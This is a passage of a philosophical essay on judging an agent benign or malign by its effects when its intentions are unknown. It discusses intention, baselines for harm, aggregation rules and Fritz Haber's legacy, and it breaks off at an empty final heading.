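# Benign and malign: judging an agent by its effects when its intentions are unknown or mixed

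## What the words benign and malign can be applied to

*Benign* and *malign* can describe either the influence something has or the will behind it. A benign tumour does not threaten the patient's life, and a benign king is a kind one. A malign lesion does damage, and a malign look shows hatred. Speakers seldom have to choose between the two senses, because people who wish others well mostly treat them well too. They do have to choose when they can see an agent's effects but not its intentions, or when its intentions are mixed. Whether they can then call the agent benign or malign because of its effects is a question in moral philosophy. It includes the questions of what to compare the effects with, which people to consider, how long a period to consider, and whether to count results that nobody could have expected.

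Both readings are old. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *benign* to the 14th century, in the sense of a gentle disposition. It dates *malign* to the same century, but in the sense "evil in nature, influence, or effect". Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) lists ill will as the first sense of *malign* and the tendency to injure as the second, with the malign aspect of planets as the example. English speakers also apply these words to lesions and climates, which don't want anything, so both words already have a use based on effects alone. It is unclear whether that use carries over to things that do want something.

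*Benign* is also ambiguous in a way that *malign* is not. It can mean harmless, as in an environmentally benign chemical, or favourable, as in a benign climate. If it means harmless, an outcome that changes nothing for anyone is benign, and an outcome that kills one person is not, however many it saves. If it means favourable, an outcome that changes nothing is neither benign nor malign, and a mixed outcome can still be benign if the good outweighs the harm. Only the favourable meaning makes *benign* the opposite of *malign*, which is a good reason to prefer it for mixed results.

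English has more exact words, taken from Latin, for wishing and doing. *Malevolent* literally meant "wishing ill" and *benevolent* "wishing well", according to Merriam-Webster's entry for *malevolent*. Grammarist's *Maleficent vs. malevolent* adds *maleficent* and *beneficent*, which concern action. A man who hopes his rich uncle will die soon but does nothing about it is malevolent without being maleficent.

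Even beneficence and maleficence are sometimes defined by intention. Grammarist defines maleficence as action intending to cause harm, while Wiktionary's entry for *malevolent* has a second sense, a harmful influence, that doesn't require intention. Philosophers have also tied *beneficence* to motive. Cullity (2007), in *Beneficence*, distinguishes a broad sense, doing good generally, from the sense that now prevails in ethics, which is furthering other people's welfare in an appropriate way and from that motive. Good done by accident counts only in the broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* similarly restricts the term to actions or rules "aimed at benefiting others". The broad sense is the useful one for judging by effects. In that sense, an agent is beneficent if it does good and maleficent if it does harm, whatever it wanted.

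### Outcomes, acts and agents

Benign and malign can describe an outcome, an act or an agent. An outcome is how things stand afterwards, such as who is alive, who is ill and who has lost a house. An act is what someone does on one occasion. An agent is whoever or whatever does it, such as a person, a company or a government. Calling an agent malign (or evil, a stronger word with its own definitions) is a claim about more than one occasion, because it implies something about what the agent is likely to do next.

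An act and the agent who performs it do not automatically deserve the same label. John Stuart Mill separated the two in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), which defends the view that acts are right in so far as they promote happiness. He held that someone who saves a drowning man does right even if he hoped to be paid. The motive affects "the worth of the agent" but not whether the act is right. Mill also granted that blameworthy acts often come from qualities that deserve praise.

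The choice of what to label benign or malign can itself depend on an intention. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies put to Mill the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and who rescues the man in order to torture him. Davies asked whether the rescue was right. In a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive, because his rescue is only the first step of an act "far more atrocious than leaving him to drown". The tyrant's plan joins the rescue and the torture into one act. An observer who sees both but doesn't know the plan has no obvious reason to count them as one act rather than two.

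### Intention, motive, foresight and risk

Mill thought that Davies had confused intention with motive. An intention is what an agent aims at in acting, either as its end or as a means to that end. A patient who has a bad tooth pulled intends the extraction as a means and relief from toothache as the end. A motive is the desire or concern that leads the agent to have the intention. Two neighbours who clear the snow from an old man's path have the same intention, but their motives differ if one acts from kindness and the other hopes to be named in his will.

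Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had already complained that talk of "good intentions" obscures this distinction. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that a speaker can call an intention good because of its consequences or because of its motive. He added that the consequences depend on circumstances that the agent mostly does not create.

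Foresight is expecting a result from what one does, whether or not one aims at it. The dental patient foresees pain but does not intend it, because the pain is a side effect, neither her end nor her means. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), which draws on criminal law, discusses this case and the reverse, in which an assassin fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits, he has still killed intentionally, so an agent can intend a result it does not expect.

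Bentham called a foreseen side effect an "obliquely" intentional consequence. His example was the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway, the king's death was obliquely intentional. The death was an end in itself if he shot the king out of hatred, and a means if he shot him to rob the corpse.

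Lawyers still differ over oblique intention. Ashton cites a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers are virtually certain to die. An English jury may infer that he intended their deaths. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute from the American Law Institute, he causes them "knowingly" but not "purposely". Keeping the word *intention* for ends and means, as the Code does, has the advantage of leaving open whether the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it matters morally. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think it does.

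Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, like a driver who knows a car may be coming but overtakes on a blind bend anyway. A negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but was not, like a driver who reverses out of a garage without considering that a child might be playing behind the car. Neither driver aims to hurt anyone. Where negligence is enough for an offence, recklessness, knowledge or purpose is also enough. A court can therefore find that a driver was *at least* negligent without being sure what, if anything, he was thinking, which it cannot do for any of the more serious categories.

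According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, older statutes relied on words like *maliciously* and *wickedly*, which had no fixed meaning, and the Model Penal Code offered legislatures four terms to replace them. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, calls this four-term scheme dominant in American criminal law. *Malign*, when applied to an agent, has much the same defect as the older words.

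### When intentions and effects disagree

With only two kinds of intention and two kinds of result, there are four possibilities. The tyrant's cell in the table below adds the enemy's escape to Davies's case.

| | Actual good | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intended good | The Good Samaritan of the parable tends a beaten traveller's wounds and cares for him at an inn. | A neighbour gives a feverish child a common medicine, and the child has an unknown allergy and dies. |
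| Intended harm | A tyrant pulls his enemy from the sea in order to torture him, and the enemy escapes unhurt on the beach. | Tyrrel shoots the king out of hatred and kills him. |

Every reading of "benign" and "malign" gives the same answer for the Samaritan and the hateful Tyrrel, so the neighbour and the tyrant are the better test cases. Under an outcome-relative classification, which depends on effects alone, the neighbour's act is malign and the tyrant's is benign. Most people will find these labels odd for the acts and odder for the agents, but perhaps not for the outcomes.

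The table also has no row for either of the two drivers, because neither intended good or harm to anyone else on the road. Its columns apply only after somebody has added up the results and found them good or bad.

Intentions can also be unavailable because the observer lacks evidence of them, even though they exist. A woman on a balcony may deliberately knock a flowerpot into the street, for example, and refuse to explain herself. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and that they had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

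Or she may have pushed the pot both to frighten a rival below and to amuse a friend beside her. Bentham called a result "concurrently" intentional when the prospect of some other result acts on the will at the same time. Her motives may be mixed too, part spite and part high spirits. Even if she described her state of mind fully and honestly, the observer would still have to decide how to weigh its parts.

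She may instead have had a seizure. The Code excludes reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis from voluntary acts, and it would be a mistake to look for a hidden purpose in a convulsion. People who call an agent's intentions "unknown" often assume that it has some. That assumption needs its own support when the agent is unfamiliar.

### The water case

In an invented example that combines these difficulties, an infection in a city's water will kill 1,000 people. An unknown agent adds a substance that ends the infection and kills 50 other people. The agent's action results in 950 fewer deaths, but the 50 would not have been infected and would have lived if nobody had touched the water.

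The same people live and die in every version of this case, whatever the agent intended. The agent might be a benevolent engineer who foresaw some deaths but could find nothing safer, or a malevolent poisoner who meant to kill the whole city but picked the wrong poison. It might be a factory manager who was at least negligent, because he wanted to get rid of a drum of waste and never asked what was in it. It might also be a sleepwalker with no relevant intention at all.

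It is also unclear which column of the table the case belongs in. The outcome is not benign in the sense of harmless. Whether it is benign in the sense of favourable depends on whether the 950 is enough to make it so, or whether the 50 have a complaint that no total can outweigh.

### Three tests of coherence

There are many ways to classify the water case by its effects, and some can be ruled out without any ethical argument. The tests below are a working standard for this question and don't come from a published theory. They refer to parameters, which are the choices we have to make when judging by effects: the baseline (the state of affairs we compare the outcome with), the people who count, the period, and whether to look at actual or expected results.

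1. Determinacy: once its parameters are fixed, the classification gives one verdict. The rule "malign if it kills anyone, benign if it saves anyone" fails, because the water case gets both labels.
2. Independence: a defender can justify the parameters without appeal to intention. A rule that counts only the deaths the agent wanted fails, since it is a judgement of intention in disguise. Mill's way of marking off the tyrant's act would fail too, though Mill never set out to do without intentions.
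3. Contrast: the classification does not put everything under one label. The rule "malign if anyone, anywhere, ever ends up worse off because of it" very probably fails, because it is hard to think of a public act of any size that leaves nobody worse off.

These conditions are easy to meet. A rule that compares deaths with and without the act only on the first day gives definite verdicts, and it classes some acts as benign and others as malign. Its defender can argue that it makes deaths easy to count. But if an agent uses a substance that kills 50 people within hours and prevents 1,000 deaths from an infection that takes weeks to kill, the rule counts the 50 deaths against the agent and ignores the 1,000 prevented.

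## Harmful compared with what: the choice of baseline

Fifty people died in the water case, but whether the agent did harm on balance depends on what we compare those deaths with. Philosophers have mainly proposed three baselines: what would have happened without the event, how people were faring before it, and what they were entitled to.

Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls the comparison with what would have happened the dominant theory and names Joel Feinberg as its most famous proponent. In the version that Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The closest world is the one most like ours in other respects. If *W* stands for well-being on the whole, the harm that event *e* does to person *S* is:

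*H*(*S*, *e*) = *W*(*S*, without *e*) − *W*(*S*, with *e*)

A positive number is a harm, a negative number is a benefit, and zero is neither. Suppose the substance in the water kills a woman of 50 who would otherwise have lived to 80. If we measure well-being crudely in years of life, it harms her by 30 years.

With a temporal baseline, the formula becomes *W*(*S*, before *e*) − *W*(*S*, after *e*), so an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh prefers this comparison to the counterfactual one but adds a kind of harm that needs no comparison, the presence of ill-being. The temporal baseline works well for injuries, since a broken leg is worse than the same leg before the break, but it works poorly for lost gains. A trustee who steals an orphan's inheritance before the orphan hears of it leaves the orphan no worse off than before.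 Unruh answers apparent counterexamples to the temporal view by distinguishing harm from harming.

A moralised baseline replaces the first term with the level of well-being that *S* was entitled to. Courts face a version of this choice when they calculate damages. Yelderman (2020), in *Damages for Privileged Harm*, asks whether a defendant who broke the law should pay less because he could have caused some of the same harm lawfully. If a factory is allowed to discharge ten tonnes of waste into a river but discharges fifteen, its neighbours could claim for the effects of all fifteen tonnes or only the extra five.

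### The water case against each baseline

Four comparisons give these results for the water case. In the third, a health team is ready to treat the water safely an hour later, early enough to save all 1,000.

| Baseline | Deaths on the baseline | Deaths with the act | Difference | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treats the water | 1,000 | 50 | 950 fewer | 1,000 people | 50 people |
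| The agent uses a safe treatment instead | 0 | 50 | 50 more | Nobody | 50 people |
| The agent does nothing and the health team acts | 0 | 50 | 50 more | Nobody | 50 people |
| The moment before the act | 0 | 50 | 50 more | Nobody | 50 people |

In the first row, 1,000 people gain and 50 different people lose. Subtracting the 50 from the 1,000 to get 950 assumes that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another.

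The second row applies only if the agent could have used a safe treatment, and people can disagree about that. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a similar case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which Veronica saves Betty from drowning but breaks her arm while pulling her out. Veronica did Betty no harm if the only alternative was not to rescue her, but arguably did harm her if she could have pulled her out unhurt. In the water case, somebody has to decide whether a treatment counts as available if it exists only in a laboratory abroad, or if the agent had never heard of it.

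The counterfactual verdict reverses in the third row. The agent, the substance and the people who live and die are the same as before, but the act now adds 50 deaths on balance instead of preventing 950. This is true even if the agent doesn't know that the health team exists. A counterfactual verdict therefore depends partly on what everyone else was about to do.

The temporal baseline gives the same answer with or without the health team, because it leaves out prevention. The 1,000 were alive before the act and are alive after it, so a count of deaths shows no benefit to them. By the same measure, a vaccine that stops an epidemic before anyone falls ill does no good.

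The moralised baseline depends on who the agent is. A water company owes its customers safe water, so the 1,000 got only what it owed them and the 50 got less. A passing stranger owes the city's residents little beyond not poisoning them. If he had done the same thing, the 1,000 would have got more than he owed them, though the 50 would still have got less.

### Preemption

The health team is one example of a backup cause, something that would have produced a result if the actual cause had not. The standard objection to the counterfactual account uses backup causes of bad results. In a case from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), which Hanna quotes, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The formula gives a harm of about zero because he would have died a moment later anyway, even though the heart attack killed him. Likewise, if a second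 poisoner would have killed the same 50 residents an hour later, the agent in the water case would have shortened each of their lives by only an hour.

Defenders answer by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, or harm in some respect. Surgery that saves a life is pro tanto harmful because it cuts the patient open, but beneficial overall. Hanna follows Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) in thinking that the heart attack was pro tanto harmful, because it caused Batman pain and belonged to a group of events that together deprived him of his future. It was not harmful overall unless the cannonball would have hurt less. Bradley granted that this is somewhat plausible, because Batman would have little reason to care which of the two killed him.

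Bradley thought the answer failed in a case from Alastair Norcross. Knight flies into a rage at Phil, a philosopher, and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not been using what he learned in anger management. The formula implies that the choking does Phil a great deal of good. Bradley objected that people could make their assaults beneficial merely by becoming the sort of maniac who would otherwise do worse.

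Hanna accepts the objection if Knight acted freely, and changes the baseline for free acts. He compares the choking with the closest world in which Knight does not freely perform an act of that type, and he sorts acts into types by the agent's fundamental intentions. Knight intended both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself. Hanna considers the intention to hurt more fundamental because it explains both the choking and what Knight would have done otherwise. So the baseline is a world in which Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all, and Phil is better off there.

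This repair doesn't help anyone who wants to classify by outcomes alone, because an observer who doesn't know what Knight intended can't tell which type of act to remove from the comparison. The classification therefore fails the independence test. Immerman has proposed a baseline that may not require knowing intentions. He compares a person's situation with how that person would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them over the same period. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), a reply to Immerman, reports his claim that this avoids the preemption problem. The comparison seems to give the right answer about Knight, since Phil would have been unhurt if Knight had done nothing to him. It is less clear how it helps when the other threat comes from somebody else. In the water case, the second poisoner would still have killed the 50 if the agent had done nothing to them.

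Philosophers have not settled the matter. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2022) compares the counterfactual account with causal accounts, on which an event harms people by causing them to be in a bad state, and concludes that probably neither is true. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (Thieme, 2025) argues that no version of the counterfactual account can answer a new form of the objection, and that a theory of harm also has to consider grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds.

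### Failing to benefit

Another of Bradley's cases concerns omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so by the formula Batman has harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour.

Klocksiem replies that the gift may not be given in the closest world. If Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it, his intention to give it away was probably weak, and Jughead might not have got it anyway. Hanna thinks this depends on Archie's reasons. If a fashion critic talked him out of the gift by mocking the hat, then in the closest world Archie may well ignore the critic and give Jughead the hat. Hanna then accepts the unwelcome conclusion that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin, though only slightly,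 because it had exactly the same effect as the Joker's harmful act, which was to make sure Robin went without the clubs.

Hanna's answer is consistent, but it is harder to accept when more is at stake. Suppose the agent in the water case has a safe treatment in a drawer, considers using it and decides to leave it there. If the event is that decision, and the agent would otherwise have used the treatment, the decision harms 1,000 people. If we instead compare the agent's conduct with doing nothing, it harms nobody, because the agent did nothing. The "world without the event" is the same as "the world in which the agent does nothing" when the event is an action, but not when it is a refusal to act.

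In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson argues more generally that the account cannot explain why harm matters, either morally or to a person's own interests.

### People who would not have existed

The counterfactual account also requires the same person to exist in both worlds. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem arises when that condition fails. Suppose that the 50 deaths lead the city to evacuate for a month. Couples conceive at different times, from different sperm and eggs, and so have different children than they otherwise would have. Traces of the substance give these children a chronic kidney disease, though their lives are well worth living.

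None of these children would have existed without the act. *W*(*S*, without *e*) may have no value for them, so that the formula gives no answer, or its value may be zero, so that the act benefits every one of them. Either way, the act harms no child, although the city now has sick children where it would have had healthy ones. The temporal baseline doesn't help, because the children had no earlier condition to decline from.

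Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that bringing people into existence can harm or benefit them. This makes the comparison with nonexistence legitimate, but these children count as beneficiaries. Gardner (2014) seeks an answer that still appeals to harm. Beckers and colleagues cite her work for the view that an event harms people by causing a state without which they would be better off. A sick child would be better off without the disease, so on this view the act harms the child even though the child exists because of it. A drawback is that the child can have a complaint against an act when no alternative would have given that same child a healthier life. Comparing the number of sick children in the two worlds avoids this difficulty, since no particular child has to appear in both.

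### Giving up on harm

In *Doing Away with Harm*, Bradley concluded from the failure of existing accounts that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Norcross, nearly as sceptical, thought that an act harms someone only in comparison with an alternative that the conversation makes salient, and that harm therefore has no fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and holds that moral theorists can still call some acts harmful without naming a comparison.

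*Harm and causation* (Northcott, 2015) takes a position between these. It treats harm as causing someone to be worse off, always in contrast with some alternative. This suits an outcome-relative classification, which needs no absolute notion of harm as long as it states the comparison. The table for the water case needs only deaths and baselines. Bradley's conclusion is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to call the agent in the water case harmful without reference to a baseline.

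### A default level of well-being

Two groups of computer scientists and philosophers have tried to repair the idea of harm with formal models of causation. Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the person concerned, and add a default utility *d*. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the actual outcome has a utility below *d*.
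- H2: the event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They speak of *strict* harm if the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse (H3).

Whether an event meets H2 depends largely on the definition of "caused". Halpern's definition, which they use, lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we imagine the event away. The cannonball didn't in fact kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

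The default *d* deals with cases where an agent fails to benefit someone. Nothing entitles Robin to golf clubs, so the default is his life without them, H1 fails, and Batman does not harm him. If Robin had been Batman's caddie for years and received new clubs every season, a higher default would be reasonable and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They give no general method for choosing the default, and they see it as a merit of their definition that people who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement to *d*.

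If being alive is the default, the act in the water case harms the 50 whether or not a second poisoner was waiting. The same reasoning should apply to good results. If we hold fixed that the health team never treated the water and remove the agent's act, the 1,000 die. The agent therefore caused their survival, even though the team would have saved them. Beckers and colleagues don't think benefit always mirrors harm, but if we blame a poisoner for deaths that someone else would have caused, it would be odd to give a rescuer no credit for lives that someone else would have saved.

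In the water case with the health team, the agent brought about the saving of 1,000 lives and the loss of 50, but the difference it made was 50 more deaths than there would have been without it. An account designed for preemption covers what the agent brought about, but whether the city was better off for the intervention depends on the difference the agent made.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default level of well-being. Let *a* be the action taken, *y* the outcome, *ā* the default action and *y\** an outcome that the default might have produced for the same person. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm is:

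*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y\** | *a*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *y\**) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

Harm is a sum over the possible values of *y\**. For each value, we take the utility the person has lost compared with the default, count a gain as zero, and weight the result by the probability of that value given what actually happened. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

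The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Of 1,000 patients given treatment 1, 500 would have recovered anyway, and the treatment cures 300 of the other 500. In total, 800 recover, the same number as with treatment 2.

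Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 200 people. Under the model's assumption that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided, 100 of them would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1. Subtracting these harms from the expected benefits of 0.3 and 0.4 gives 0.3 for both treatments, which matches the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

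Counting recoveries cannot reveal this difference. If the allergy happened to affect only patients whom the disease would have killed, treatment 2 would harm nobody and would still show 800 recoveries. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, therefore distinguish counterfactual harm, which depends on unmeasurable predictions about individuals, from "interventionist" harm, which depends only on what experiments show. The water example stipulates that the 50 would have lived, but a real observer would have to infer it. An outcome-relative classification may therefore avoid relying on hidden intentions but still depend on facts that nobody can observe.

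Separating harm from benefit also lets us give harm more weight. Richens and colleagues subtract an extra λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. In the water case, with inaction as the default and lives as the unit, the benefit is 1,000 and the harm is 50. The act is better than inaction if 1,000 exceeds 50 × (1 + λ), which is true when λ is below 19. Someone who thinks the act is worse than leaving the infection alone must give each death it caused more weight than 20 lives saved. If the health team was on its way, the benefit is 0 and the act is worse than inaction even when λ is 0.

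Each group has criticized the other's default. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful, since comparing it with itself gives zero harm. If prescribing the standard drug is the default, a doctor who prescribes it does no harm even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural comparison here is no treatment.

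In return they describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer harmed him, because we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, and then a rescue would have succeeded. Holding facts fixed gives the right result for Batman's heart attack but seems to give the wrong one here.

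### Choosing a default without intentions or duties

Richens and colleagues don't offer a general method for choosing the default, and in their examples it often depends on the agent's duty. If a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 leaves a patient untreated, the default is treatment 1 and the expected harm is above zero. If a bystander with no duty of care does the same, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

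Richens and colleagues appeal to the agent's reasons when they compare two cases with the same causal structure. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the second, Alice shoots Bob dead, painlessly, because it is the only way to stop Eve from torturing him to death. They think that Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. To get both results, they count only her direct effect on Bob in the robbery, but her total effect in the shooting, including what she prevents Eve from doing. They justify the difference by pointing out that Alice shot Bob in order to prevent the torture.

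An observer who doesn't know why Alice acted can still report that, in each story, her direct effect on Bob was bad and her total effect on him was good. We need to consider her intention only when we want a single answer that fits our intuitions about both stories.

One baseline that doesn't depend on intentions or duties is the best action available to the agent. No act can turn out better than that, so no act would be benign in the favourable sense. At most it would do no damage, so this baseline is a poor way to tell benign acts from malign ones.

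Another baseline is what people usually do, which an observer could establish by counting. But in a city where officials usually steal the flood relief money, an official who stole it would do no harm by this measure. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by also considering what people are entitled to expect.

A baseline of entitlement can pass the independence test, which rules out appeals to intention but not to duty. A water company owes its customers safe water whatever its engineers intend. But a moralised baseline requires agreement on who owes what to whom before anyone can classify an outcome, and with an unknown agent we may not know its role or whether it has any duties. Bradley also objected that a falling boulder harms a man in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. A moralised account has trouble with boulders and earthquakes, which have no duties, and with justified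 killing in self-defence, which surely harms the attacker.

The remaining baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing and everyone else had responded to that as they chose. It is the most defensible default when an agent's intentions and duties are unknown, because the people it affects have reason to ask whether they would have been better off if it had done nothing. This baseline doesn't suit every purpose. By this standard, neither a lifeguard nor a tourist who watches a swimmer drown does any harm, although only the lifeguard had a duty to help. A critic who wants to blame the lifeguard has to use another baseline and say which one.

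## Effects on humanity: who is counted and for how long

With a baseline, we can work out how much each person gained or lost from an act. To call the act good or bad for *humanity*, we also need a rule of aggregation, which combines those results into one verdict. The most familiar rule is to add up everyone's welfare. Others are based only on average welfare, the welfare of the worst off, whether the species survives, or whether anyone suffers serious harm.

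Suppose that all of humanity lives on two islands, and that we can score each person's welfare from 0 (no better than not living) to 10. The 100 people on the northern island are at 9, and the 100 on the southern island are at 2. An agent then diverts a river. The northerners fall to 5 and the southerners rise to 4. A third island also becomes habitable, and 100 people who would not otherwise have existed live there at 4. If a serious harm is a loss of at least 3 points, the rules give these labels:

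| Rule | Without the act | With the act | The act is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 1,100 | 1,300 | Benign |
| Average welfare | 5.5 | 4.3 | Malign |
| Welfare of the worst off | 2 | 4 | Benign |
| Survival of the species | Humanity survives | Humanity survives | Neither |
| No serious harm to anyone | Nobody loses | 100 people lose 4 points each | Malign |

More information about the islands would not settle which label is right, because people can agree on every number in the table and still prefer different rules.

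Each rule has awkward consequences. Under the average rule, the act would be malign if the third island had filled up and the other two had not changed, because the average would have fallen from 5.5 to 5, although nobody would be worse off. Under the worst-off rule, the act would still be benign if the northerners had dropped to 4. The rule against serious harm makes almost every large public work malign, because somebody usually dies building a long tunnel. The survival rule makes almost everything neither benign nor malign, because few acts threaten the species. These last two rules come close to failing the contrast test.

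The sum is probably closest to what people mean by "good for humanity", and it counts everyone's welfare. In the water case, with untreated water as the baseline, the act is benign under the sum because 950 fewer people die. Under the worst-off rule it ties with the baseline, since some residents die either way. Under the rule against serious harm it is malign, however many people it saves.

### Future people and other species

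In the island example, the northerners lose 400 points between them and the southerners gain 200. The sum rises only because the newcomers add 400. If we leave out people who would not otherwise have existed, the same act is malign.

If future people are counted, adding up everyone's welfare can favour a larger population that is worse off. Suppose that, because of a new crop, 20 billion people will be alive in a century at a welfare of 3, instead of 10 billion at 5. The sum rises from 50 billion to 60 billion but the average falls, so the crop is benign by the sum and malign by the average. Derek Parfit called the extreme version of this the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, the sum is higher in some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

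We could avoid this by counting only people who will exist whatever the agent does. But because of the non-identity problem, almost nobody in the distant future meets that condition. If a company buries waste that will poison a region in 300 years, this rule excludes most of the victims. That seems a worse result than Parfit's if we are judging effects on humanity and not just on the people now alive.

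Counting only humans is also a choice. If the substance in the water case kills every fish in the river, the total for humanity changes only to the extent that people eat the fish or enjoy having them there. The phrase "for humanity" makes this restriction explicit, and it passes the independence test because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. But an act that is benign for humanity may not be benign overall, and an extraterrestrial who weighed all species equally would need a different total.

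### Fritz Haber

Any judgement of the German chemist Fritz Haber by his effects depends heavily on who is counted and for how long. In 1908 he filed a patent for making ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch developed the method on an industrial scale. Manufacturers use ammonia to make both fertiliser and explosives. Haber also took the initiative in bringing poison gas to the battlefields of the First World War.

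Erisman, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that ammonia synthesis fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. They credit it with about 4 billion births since 1908, or 42% of all births in that time. These estimates assume that, without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Later figures depend heavily on theirs. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) keeps the share at 48% for every year after 2008, so the number of people it counts as fed rises only with population. It cites a separate estimate of about 3.8 billion people fed in 2019, also roughly half of humanity.

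The number of deaths depends on which of Haber's activities we include. The United Nations disarmament office's *Chemical Weapons* gives nearly 100,000 deaths from gas in the First World War, and Reaching Critical Will's *Chemical weapons* gives 90,000 among 1.3 million casualties. Both totals include people gassed by Germany's enemies. The BBC's *Fritz Haber* recounts that Haber's work also led to Zyklon B, the gas that the Nazis later used in their death camps.

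The figure for explosives is much larger and less certain. Erisman and colleagues, citing an online historical atlas, link ammonia from the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. Not all of these deaths depended on the process. Armies had explosives made from Chilean saltpetre before 1908, and many of these people would have died in wars anyway. But the Allies were blockading Germany's saltpetre, and Erisman and colleagues think that ammonia prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory.

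If we take the highest figure for explosives, there were about 27 births for every death. The sum is then very likely to be positive, unless the added lives were poor or the population growth made everyone else much worse off. The rule against serious harm gives the opposite result. If we count only people who would have existed anyway, we need to know how many of them would have starved, and we can't work that out from the estimates. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) counts people who would have died early together with people who would never have been born.

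Erisman and colleagues themselves question how beneficial the consequences have been on balance. Besides the wars, they point to polluted air and water, lost biodiversity, and about 850 million people who were still undernourished.

### Dividing the credit

Haber relied on others to feed people. Robert Le Rossignol helped him build the laboratory apparatus, Bosch made the process work in a factory, and plant breeders and irrigation engineers helped raise yields. Under the counterfactual formula, each of them gets credit for whatever would not have happened without him. If the process needed both Haber and Bosch, each made a difference of 4 billion births, and their credits add up to 8 billion. An equal split avoids the double counting and gives each man 2 billion. If we decide that Le Rossignol was necessary too, Haber's share drops to 1.3 billion, although he did the same work.

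Our World in Data concludes that neither beans nor manure could have supplied farmers with nitrogen on the same scale as Haber's process. The process was therefore hard to replace, but another chemist might have found it. If someone else would have discovered it in 1918, Haber's own contribution was to bring the process and its uses in war forward by ten years.

If Haber is excused from the deaths caused by explosives because generals and soldiers freely chose to use them, the same reasoning applies to the benefits of the fertiliser, which farmers freely chose to use. A defender of an outcome-relative classification who counts the effects of the farmers' choices but not the soldiers' has to explain why. Saying that Haber wanted to feed people would fail the independence test. It would also be incomplete, because Erisman and colleagues report that he wanted to supply explosives as well.

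The gas deaths are easier to attribute to Haber, because fewer people's choices came between his work and those deaths. But the British also used chlorine, at Loos, in the same year as the German attack at Ypres, and anyone making a full count of the effects of Haber's work has to decide whether to include the victims of the British attack.

### The date of judgement

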